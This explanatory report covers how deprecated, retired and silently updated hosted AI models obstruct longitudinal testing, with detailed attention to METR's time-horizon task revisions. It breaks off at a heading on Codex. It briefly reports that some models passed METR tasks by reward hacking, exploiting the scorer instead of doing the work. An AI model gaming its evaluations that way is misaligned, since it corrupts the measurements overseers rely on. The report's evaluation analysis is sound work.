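# How retired and silently updated AI models hinder independent testing over time

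## What outside testers need in order to compare models over time

Most advanced AI language models are hosted, meaning that the developer (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for example) runs the model on computers it controls, and customers exchange text with it over the internet. People outside these companies test what hosted models can do and how safely they behave. Some also measure change by applying the same test, or linked tests, over months or years, which is called longitudinal testing. It works only if the tester can still reach the model she measured earlier, or can at least tell that the current model is different.

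METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a long-running series of model evaluations. METR, a research organisation, gives AI models software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In January, METR (2026) adopted Inspect for the series, an open-source program for running evaluations written by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The research institute Epoch AI also presents the series, as *METR Time Horizons*, among its pages of scores on standard tests. Academic groups test hosted models for their own papers and also use them as research tools. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers relied on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex when OpenAI announced in March 2023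 that it would discontinue the model.

### The parts behind a model's name

A tester might write 100 questions in January 2026, send each one to a hosted model and mark 71 of the answers correct. If she sends the same questions again in December, whether the two scores are comparable depends on several things that people usually group together as "the model".

At the bottom are the weights, the learned numbers that training produced. They turn a text into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nobody can use them without a serving stack, which is everything around the weights that shapes the output:

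- the system prompt, standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text
- filters that block some requests or answers
- routing, which decides what model or machine handles a request
- the numerical precision of the arithmetic
- the sampling settings that govern how the system picks each token.

Two companies can serve identical weights and still offer different systems. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has released. Together AI and Groq are both inference hosts, companies that serve models made by others. Together AI states that it serves the model in a four-bit number format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses.

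The tester's program reaches the model through an endpoint, which is an address with a request format, and each request includes a model name. The name may identify a snapshot, a single version that the developer says will not change, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, contrasts the alias gpt-4o with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and advises programmers always to specify the snapshot and record it with the results.

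Testers can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, a name in the same format, is itself a snapshot. Google offers "stable" names, which it says "usually" do not change, and "latest" names, which it re-points with every new release.

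If some of the 100 questions require the model to write, run and correct a program, the tester also needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools and takes it through the task step by step. She can keep the scaffold as long as she likes, but it has to work with the endpoint.

### The same 100 questions in December

Suppose that in January she used a dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September Anthropic announced its deprecation, meaning that it would withdraw the model on a date it named. Retirement followed on 30 November 2026, and since then, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains, requests to the model fail. In December her program collects 100 error messages. (OpenAI calls the same stage "shutdown".)

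With Google's alias gemini-flash-latest, she would have received 100 answers and no error, but the answers could well have come from a different model. That is arguably worse than an error, because her results would not show whether the model had changed.

The tester's problem might also be the endpoint. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, one of the routes by which programs reached its models, on 26 August 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A program written for that route now fails whichever model it requests, even if the model is still available through another route. The tester can rewrite her program for the replacement, but then she has changed part of her test setup between the two measurements.

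The last possibility is a silent update, a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Such a change can leave the weights untouched. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each snapshot but says it may change the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Testers can account for a change more easily if the provider discloses it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Testers who read the notice could separate image scores recorded before the fix from those recorded after it. Without the notice, they would have had no reason to do so, because the model names had not changed.

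### Three comparisons

Longitudinal testing covers three different comparisons, and the obstacles do not affect them equally.

A tester may want to repeat the same test on the same model to check whether the earlier result was right. She may also want to give an old model a new test to see how far later models have come. For example, if newer models answer all 100 of her questions correctly by December and she writes 100 harder ones, she can't compare the old model's score of 71 with the new scores until the old model has taken the new test. Or she may want to know whether the system people use under a product name has changed, rather than study a particular version.

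| Comparison | Retirement | Silent update | Endpoint withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same test, later | Blocks it | Undermines it: the rerun may reach a different system | Blocks it if no other route serves the snapshot; otherwise adds a difference in method |
| Old model, new test | Blocks it | Undermines it: the new score may not describe the system first tested | As above, and the scaffold may need rebuilding |
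| Same product name over time | Does not block it, but rules out new questions to the earlier version | Is the thing to detect; leaves the tester to infer its date and cause | Interrupts the series until she adapts her program |

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, shows how retiring a model can prevent testers from repeating a test. He measured how consistently eight models, all reached through one commercial service, recovered the structure of a written prompt. Within ten weeks, the service had withdrawn four of them. A ninth model, from DeepSeek, had returned no successful result in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that his own program may have stopped waiting too soon. Repeating the test once with a longer wait would probably have identified the cause, but by then the model was gone. Because these were open models, anyone with enough hardware could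 still run the weights, but not the service that Sarkar measured.

Model retirement is one of several reasons that published results are hard to check, and perhaps not the main one. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 studies and judged only five fit for reproduction; none of the five reproduced completely. Deprecated models were an obstacle in at least four studies, but missing code, thin documentation and unreported settings also caused much of the difficulty. Authors can fix most of these omissions if asked, but they cannot restore a retired model.

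Of these comparisons, only the product-name comparison calls for testing an alias. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the latest model available in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November 2026. A tester tracking ChatGPT as the public uses it wants those changes in her data. She needs to have the earlier answers on file and ask her questions the same way each time. She needs the old version to stay online only if she finds a difference and wants to investigate it with new questions.

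### Randomness is a separate problem

Language models can give different answers to the same question even when no one has changed anything. The system normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the system favours the most likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks that token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

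In practice, a model given the same prompt at temperature 0 does not always produce the same text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The texts differed because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which depends on other customers' traffic. When He and colleagues substituted routines that add in the same order regardless of load, all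 1,000 texts matched, but a customer of a hosted service cannot make that substitution.

Small differences grow when a model works through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their setups ten times on 500 programming tasks. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread.

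Testers need to run the same test several times at each date, because a model's score can vary by chance from one run to the next. Suppose a model is consistently right or consistently wrong on 67 of a tester's 100 questions and has an even chance of getting each of the other 33 right. (METR reports roughly this pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours.) The standard deviation of a single run's score is then √(33 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.9 points, and that of the difference between two single runs is about 4.1. Chance alone could easily produce a fall from 71 in January to 66 in December. With ten runs at each date, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is about 1.3 points, so chance would rarely produce a five-point gap.

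Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary number of runs in advance. For the usual standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference) the approximate formula is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of runs on each side, σ the standard deviation of a single run and δ the difference to detect. With σ at 1.5 points, near what they measured, a two-point difference takes about nine runs on each side and a one-point difference about 36.

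More runs make each version's average score more precise, but they don't remove the difference between versions. The tester also can't add runs to a January score after that snapshot is retired. If she ran the questions only once in January, that score keeps its uncertainty of 2.9 points, however many times she tests the successor in December.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed can reduce variation within a snapshot but does not ensure that the provider will still serve that snapshot later. Some providers are also removing such settings. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature, and Anthropic dropped the setting from the version of its request format dated 21 October 2026. A tester who resends her January request unchanged may find that it fails under the new format.

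### Why tests of dangerous capabilities are especially exposed

Some tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack, helping someone make a biological weapon or acting for long periods outside human control. Running old models on new tests matters most here, because once models solve nearly every task, a test can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, and the testers have to write harder tasks. METR already warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

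When testers change the tasks in a test, the new scores are no longer directly comparable with the old ones. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for one GPT-4 snapshot fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Comparing GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one would have understated the growth between them. To avoid this error, testers need to run the old models on the new tasks, which is possible only if those models are still available.

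The serving stack also affects dangerous-capability tests more than, say, translation tests, because providers design their filters to catch the kinds of requests that dangerous-capability tests contain. If a provider tightens a filter between January and December, the score can fall sharply even though the model's weights and underlying abilities have not changed. A tester who sees only the answers may struggle to tell a stricter filter from a less capable model.

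Blankvoort recommends open models to researchers because a researcher with her own copy of the weights does not depend on the developer's timetable. But running a very large model takes hardware that many groups lack, and renting a host brings back some of the dependence. For open models, METR has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and stably and also retains no data, since METR keeps its tasks private. Outside testers cannot hold the weights of closed models, because the developers do not release them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but it also lists as a downside of retirement that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies".

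## How snapshots and access routes are withdrawn

Developers define the stages a hosted model passes through between release and withdrawal. Anthropic has four. An active model has full support. A legacy model receives no more updates and may be withdrawn next. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 but has not yet announced its retirement date. Requests for a retired model return a 404 ("not found") error. OpenAI now has three stages: active, deprecated and shutdown.

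Testers can still run a deprecated model until it shuts down, but those who haven't used it before may not have access. Google Cloud keeps the endpoints of deprecated open models running for existing workloads but may restrict new use. OpenAI placed a similar limit on gpt-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepted longer texts. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, only existing users could reach the model from 17 June 2024 until it shut down on 6 June 2025. Groups that had never used it therefore lost the chance to check other groups' results on it almost a year before the shutdown.

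Some retired model names still accept requests but send them to a different model. On 15 May 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, retired eight models and redirected their names to newer ones. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, a request for grok-4-0709 now goes to grok-4.3 with its reasoning effort (how much the model works through before answering) set to low. A tester who reran her questions on "Grok 4" in June would have received answers from grok-4.3 at low effort, and she could easily have mistaken the difference for a change in Grok 4. Similarly, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash on 10 September 2026 and, according to its *Change Log*, temporarily routed the old name to the successor, V4.1 Flash.

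Both companies announced these redirects, so they are not silent updates. An unattended program won't detect the announcement, but it can save the model name returned with each answer. For an image model whose name xAI redirected in November, xAI's *grok-imagine-image-quality Retirement on November 2, 2026* (2026) confirms that the returned name shows which model served the request.

### How much notice testers get

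Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Every notice since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days, whereas Claude 2 had 181 days and Claude 3 Opus 189. For each active model, Anthropic also lists a date, one year after release, before which it does not expect to retire the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed that date on 15 October 2026 and was still active in early December. A tester who starts a series of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 can reasonably plan on having access only until 22 September 2027.

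OpenAI's written minimum notice periods are longer for most models. They are six months for generally available models and three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as those built for coding. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but only three months for the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut those down on 14 January 2027. These snapshots don't resemble OpenAI's examples of specialised variants, and OpenAI cites no safety or compliance concern in its list. On 30 October a customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and the written policy seems to support the complaint.

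Google makes weaker commitments. Its *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates, and Google promises to communicate the exact date in advance without saying how far. For previews, the minimum notice is two weeks, which a user cited in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. Google had announced the deprecation of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and planned the shutdown for 9 March, 11 days later. The short notice mattered because Google's list shows no stable Gemini 3 Pro, so the preview was the only version that testers could measure.

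xAI and DeepSeek have set their periods case by case. xAI gave the image model 60 days. DeepSeek gave three months to its old names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, but retired V4 Flash on the day it released the successor. It offered one model, V3.2-Speciale, for only two weeks and wrote the expiry date into the address of the endpoint.

Announced retirement dates can change, usually to the tester's benefit. In September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October to 15 March 2027 (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*). Retirement lists can also be inconsistent. In June and August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, 26 March and 23 October. Several important older snapshots, including gpt-4-0613, o1 and the first GPT-4o, were also due to shut down on 23 October. By 18 November, OpenAI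 had removed all of these models from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it shut them down as planned, although its changelog doesn't record this.

Testers can miss a retirement notice. Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are actively using the model, and someone who runs a test twice a year may not count as an active user. OpenAI's endpoint for listing models can include a shutdown date for each, so a tester's program can check it daily and start a last round of runs when a date appears.

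Advance notice of a model's withdrawal helps only with tests that already exist. In 60 days, a tester can repeat an old test to add runs to its score, or give the model a newly finished test, but not the harder test she will need to write next year.

### How long models stay in service

The table shows how long some well-known models were available from their developers. The Claude release dates come from endoflife.date, a public tracker of product lifetimes. For OpenAI's models, the count starts from the date in the full snapshot name.

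| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 1,108 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 768 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 360 |
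| GPT-4.5-preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 137 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1 December 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 14 |

The two oldest models in the table lasted more than two years, while the Claude models released in 2025 lasted 12 to 14 months. A tester who measured each model at release and again a year later could have retested Claude Opus 4 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was withdrawn five days before the second test. Even a six-month interval would have been too long to retest GPT-4.5-preview or Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

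These are a few prominent cases rather than a sample, so they don't establish an average. They do show that a model's age is a poor guide to whether it is still available. OpenAI released GPT-4.5-preview almost two years after the original GPT-4 snapshot but withdrew it more than eight months before that snapshot.

### Endpoints, fine-tuning and settings

A tester can also become unable to run a test on a model that is still available, if the developer withdraws the access route or setting the test relied on.

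OpenAI's completions endpoint is the oldest case. It took a piece of text and returned a continuation, whereas the newer chat endpoints take a list of messages and present them to the model as a conversation. Some tests need the older form, such as those that give the model half a document and examine what it writes next. OpenAI retired the first group of models served this way in January 2024. It scheduled later ones, including davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for 28 September 2026, and the completions versions of GPT-4 for 23 October. These retirements remove the models as well as the access route, so the loss affects comparison with their successors. A tester has to rewrite the test as a conversation for a chat model, and the new wording may itself change the score.

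The Assistants API, which closed in August 2026, stored conversations on OpenAI's servers and offered built-in tools, such as one for searching a customer's files. A tester who used it was measuring the model together with OpenAI's handling of the conversation. Rebuilding the test on the replacement, the Responses API, changes that handling. Testers could have measured the effect by running both versions of the test during the year's notice OpenAI gave, but they can't now that the old API is closed.

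Testers can lose material they keep on a provider's servers when the service closes. In October 2026 a customer on OpenAI's forum was trying to find old assistant prompts. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026 and recommended moving to a program called Promptfoo. Customers stored test questions on Evals, along with the graders that mark the answers. If a tester's new grader is slightly stricter than the old one, her scores will fall even though the model and the questions are the same.

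The end of fine-tuning is harder to work around. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples that the customer supplies. Safety researchers use it to find out, for example, how easily a model can unlearn its refusals, or whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
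- From 2 July, the same applied to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027, existing customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs either.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. So the group that published a fine-tuning experiment can still query the model it trained, and until January it may be able to train another. Groups with no history of fine-tuning at OpenAI are best placed to check the result independently, but they have been unable to repeat the experiment since May, even if the original snapshot is still available for ordinary requests.

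Settings disappear more gradually. The request format in which Anthropic dropped temperature also rejects top_k, which limits the model's choice to the k most likely tokens, and top_p, which limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Testers can still use earlier versions of the format, which accept all three settings for models before Claude Opus 4.7 but only the default values for Opus 4.7 and later models.

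This breaks any series of tests run at temperature 0, because testers can still use that setting with Claude Opus 4.6 but not with Opus 4.7. The sensible fix is to rerun Opus 4.6 at the default setting while it is still available, which Anthropic guarantees only until 5 February 2027. This gives the tester comparable scores for the two models, but she can't do the same for any older models that Anthropic has already retired.

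OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also interrupts comparisons with earlier models in two ways. It doesn't return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, so testers can't run it through tests that use them to measure how close a model came to giving a different answer. It also uses tools only through the Responses API, so testers need to rewrite scaffolds built for the older Chat Completions endpoint before running Astra in them. Ideally, they also rerun an older model in the new scaffold.

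### The same model on another host

Each retirement date applies to a particular service. Anthropic's dates cover the services it operates, including some that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, so a snapshot retired from Anthropic's service may still be available there.

xAI redirected the name "Grok 4" on 15 May 2026, while the cloud company Oracle only deprecated the model that day and kept it available until 15 August, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*. A tester who missed xAI's deadline could therefore still use Oracle's service for three months. She would have had to check whether Oracle hosted the model itself or reached it through "external calls", because only a model hosted by Oracle is clearly a separate copy.

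A company may retire the same model on different dates in different services. According to the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, one of two Google services listed the model for retirement on 20 October 2026, while the other had no announced date. OpenAI also has separate timetables for ChatGPT and its programming interface (API). It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left API access unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, as OpenAI announced, but is available through the API until 1 April 2027. Testers can therefore continue to test GPT-5.1 through the API, but without ChatGPT's system prompt and tools.

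The same caution applies to any second host, because two hosts can run the same weights in different systems. OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock, for instance, offer different features in different regions. A rerun on another host can show roughly whether an old result holds up, but if the scores disagree, the tester can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the second system was different. She can reduce this doubt by running the test on both hosts before the first one withdraws the model. If the scores differ by no more than chance would explain, she has some reason to continue the series on the second host.

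Hosts also retire open models. Google Cloud scheduled 16 of them for retirement on 21 October 2026, including Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and suggested that customers deploy the models themselves. The inference host Baseten had already withdrawn the same version of DeepSeek-R1 in December 2025, according to its *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)*.

### Why developers retire models, and what dedicated capacity offers

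A publicly available model needs computers ready to run it, even when it gets few requests. Anthropic says it retires models to free this capacity for new releases. OpenAI has cited reliability, declining usage and a simpler choice for developers. xAI wants to concentrate on its newest generation of models.

These reasons fit commercial customers better than testers. A cheaper and more capable successor is a good replacement for most customers, but a tester who wants to measure the improvement needs the old model for comparison. Testers also send few requests between measurements, so their use barely shows in usage figures. Developers sometimes reverse a decision when enough customers object. DeepSeek kept V4 Pro running past 14 September 2026 in response to demand, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after subscribers complained. A handful of research groups is unlikely to have the same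 effect.

Customers can sometimes keep access to a little-used model by paying for dedicated capacity. The inference host FriendliAI may retire open models that few customers use on shared endpoints, but its *When is a model deprecated from Model API* states that it does not deprecate models on dedicated endpoints, where a customer has reserved the capacity. OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to arrange dedicated capacity for its closed models after the shutdown date by contacting its sales team.

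This could be valuable to testers because it would let them rerun old tests on the retired snapshot and run new ones. But OpenAI doesn't promise it to anyone, and its deprecation policy doesn't specify the price, how long access would last, or whether the filters and other parts of the serving stack would stay the same. A university group may not be able to afford the arrangement, and any other group that wants to check its new results will need a separate contract.

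## What retirement has done to published test series and studies

METR's time-horizon series goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so developers have had years to withdraw the models in it. METR changed its tasks in January and November 2026, and each change raised the question of which older models METR could still run.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections: HCAST (varied software work), RE-Bench (machine-learning research) and SWAA (very short tasks). METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each model it then fits a curve that links human time to the model's chance of success:

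p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

### Fourteen of 33 models

In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 102 of the resulting 228 unchanged. It made these changes because some descriptions were confusing, some scoring programs contained errors, and models could pass some tasks by reward hacking (exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work). METR also raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old tasks and 2.3 times with the new ones. Keeping the old tasks would have preserved comparisons with earlier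 results but left METR's estimates for the strongest models very imprecise.

METR had old estimates for 33 models and made new ones for 14. It gives three reasons for leaving models out:

- the model was no longer publicly available
- the model needed large changes to the scaffold
- the model was far behind the best when it came out, so a new estimate would hardly affect the trend.

METR does not say how many of the 19 omitted models fall under each reason, but its published comparison narrows the possibilities. It contains five models with an old estimate and no new one: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Their developers still offered all five in January, so retirement can't explain their omission. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its page again on 3 February, so it was still catching up. METR cites GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as models that needed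 scaffold changes. It has not published which reasons applied to each of the other 11.

METR didn't run GPT-2 on the new tasks, even though OpenAI published the model's weights, so nobody can retire it. Fitting a 2019 model into a 2026 scaffold takes work, and GPT-2 would probably have a time horizon of a few seconds.

METR avoided losing two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, by running them on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. It used Vivaria, its older test software, because it had not yet moved to Inspect. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-32k in June 2025, more than seven months before METR published the new estimates. The early runs were possible because the added tasks came from HCAST, which already existed. METR had held these tasks back until they passed its quality checks.

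### Did the change of software matter?

A tester who changes tasks and software at the same time needs a way to separate the two effects. METR ran three models in all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
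| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks, which suggests that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the new tasks, the difference nearly disappeared. This is reassuring about GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, which have results only for the new tasks in Vivaria, but it isn't proof. Both models might have been sensitive in their own ways, and METR can't check now unless OpenAI gives it special access.

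METR's timing was also lucky, because Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, three weeks after METR published these results. If METR had changed its software in March, it would have lost one of its three full comparisons.

### The joined trend

METR's best-known result is the rate at which the horizon of the leading models doubles. To keep a trend line back to 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for the later models. The combined line gives a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before.

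The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the early points are the same numbers in both lines. METR also notes that the joined line fits slightly less well. Progress may have sped up after 2023, or the poorer fit may come from combining old estimates from one set of tasks with new estimates from another. Running GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks would help decide between these explanations.

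The trend since 2023 changed much more, from 165 days per doubling to 131. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. Its estimate fell 35% for GPT-4 0314, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and 57% for GPT-4 1106, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320.

A calculation with only two models shows how much the doubling time depends on the older one. The doubling time is the number of days between their releases divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. OpenAI released GPT-4 0314 on 14 March 2023 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 986 days later.

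| Estimates used | GPT-4 0314 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 5.4 min | 289 min | 172 days |
| Old for GPT-4, new for Opus | 5.4 min | 320 min | 167 days |
| Both new | 3.5 min | 320 min | 151 days |

The middle row is what METR would have had if it had been unable to rerun GPT-4. It contains only about a fifth of the change between the first row and the last. So an old estimate that nobody has repeated is a weak anchor for a trend. A tester who updates only the recent end of her series can get the growth rate wrong even if every new measurement is sound. (METR fits its line to many models, so its own figures differ from these.)

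In defence of the old estimates, METR had published them with wide margins of uncertainty. The old range for GPT-4 0314, 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, includes the new estimate, and METR found that new estimates generally fell inside the old ranges. The two trends since 2023 also use slightly different sets of models, so some of the change from 165 to 131 days may come from that difference.

The size of the fall may also exaggerate the change in what METR measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes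 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Both GPT-4 versions fall inside that flat stretch. If Fithian is right, a small difference in ability or in the choice of tasks could shift their horizons by several minutes, which is a large percentage when the estimate is under ten minutes. This makes a 57% drop less alarming as evidence about GPT-4, but it also makes the old horizons less useful as reference points.

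The missing models may not matter much for the headline trend. METR's third reason concerns models that never led the field, and the number of leading models with estimates fell less sharply, from 17 to 11. The gaps matter more for other questions. Measuring how long cheaper models take to catch up with the best ones, for example, requires results for the models that METR had least reason to rerun.

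### How many could METR rerun in December?

METR's January comparison gives new estimates for seven named models. The table shows which ones testers could still reach through the developer's own public service on 4 December 2026. The horizons are the ones METR published in January, before a statistical correction in March.

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 3.5 | Ended 26 March 2026 |
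| GPT-4 1106 | 3.6 | Apparently ended 23 October 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | Ended 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | Ended 15 June 2026 |
| o3 | 121 | Available until 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | Available until 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | No commitment beyond 24 November 2026 |

At most three of the seven models were still available. GPT-5 and o3 were due to be retired a week later, on 11 December. Claude Opus 4.5 may already have been retired, because the year of service that Anthropic had led customers to expect had just ended. After 11 December, at most one of the seven would be left, ten and a half months after METR published the estimates.

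The losses are also concentrated at one end of the range. The seven models' time horizons run from 3.5 to 320 minutes, about six and a half doublings, while those of the three that might have remained span less than one and a half. If METR wrote a new set of tasks in 2027, at best it could test only Claude Opus 4.5 of these seven, and one old model isn't enough to measure how fast the horizon had been growing.

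This count covers only public services. Another host may still serve some of the Claude models. METR sometimes tests models that aren't public, so it may also be able to arrange access that a group independently checking its work couldn't get.

Rerunning an evaluation takes time even when the model is still available. According to METR, an evaluation runs every task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but equipment fails and tasks need fixing. Afterwards, people review the runs that look like reward hacking. A team that began on 4 December with everything prepared could probably have recorded runs of o3 and GPT-5 on new tasks before the shutdown and reviewed them later, but a team that still had to choose a scaffold would have struggled.

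Because METR has limited capacity, developers can also retire a model before METR measures it. METR published its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after the preview came out and only 34 days before Google withdrew it. In August 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR can add missing estimates only while the developers still serve the models.

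### METR's new tasks in November

On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research and concluded that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended and call for judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

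The loss of older models affects these additions unequally. If current models can't design a useful evaluation, GPT-4 almost certainly couldn't either, so a tester would learn little by running it. The same goes for running GPT-4 on tasks that take a human several days. The useful comparisons are with models that would sometimes succeed. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are more likely to do so than GPT-4, at least on the easier long tasks, and both are among the models that developers withdrew or were about to withdraw in 2026.

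Tasks that call for judgement also lack the long record that METR has for software tasks. Once models start to produce useful evaluation designs, testers will want to know when the improvement began, but they'll be able to check only the models that METR ran at the time or can still access.

METR's account of its January revision is unusually detailed. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor Epoch AI appears to have documented a comparable case in which retirement forced it to drop models from a test series. Such cases may still have occurred, because testers seldom publish lists of the runs they could not do. Epoch AI takes the horizons on its page directly from METR's analysis, so its data has the same gaps.

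### The withdrawal of Codex

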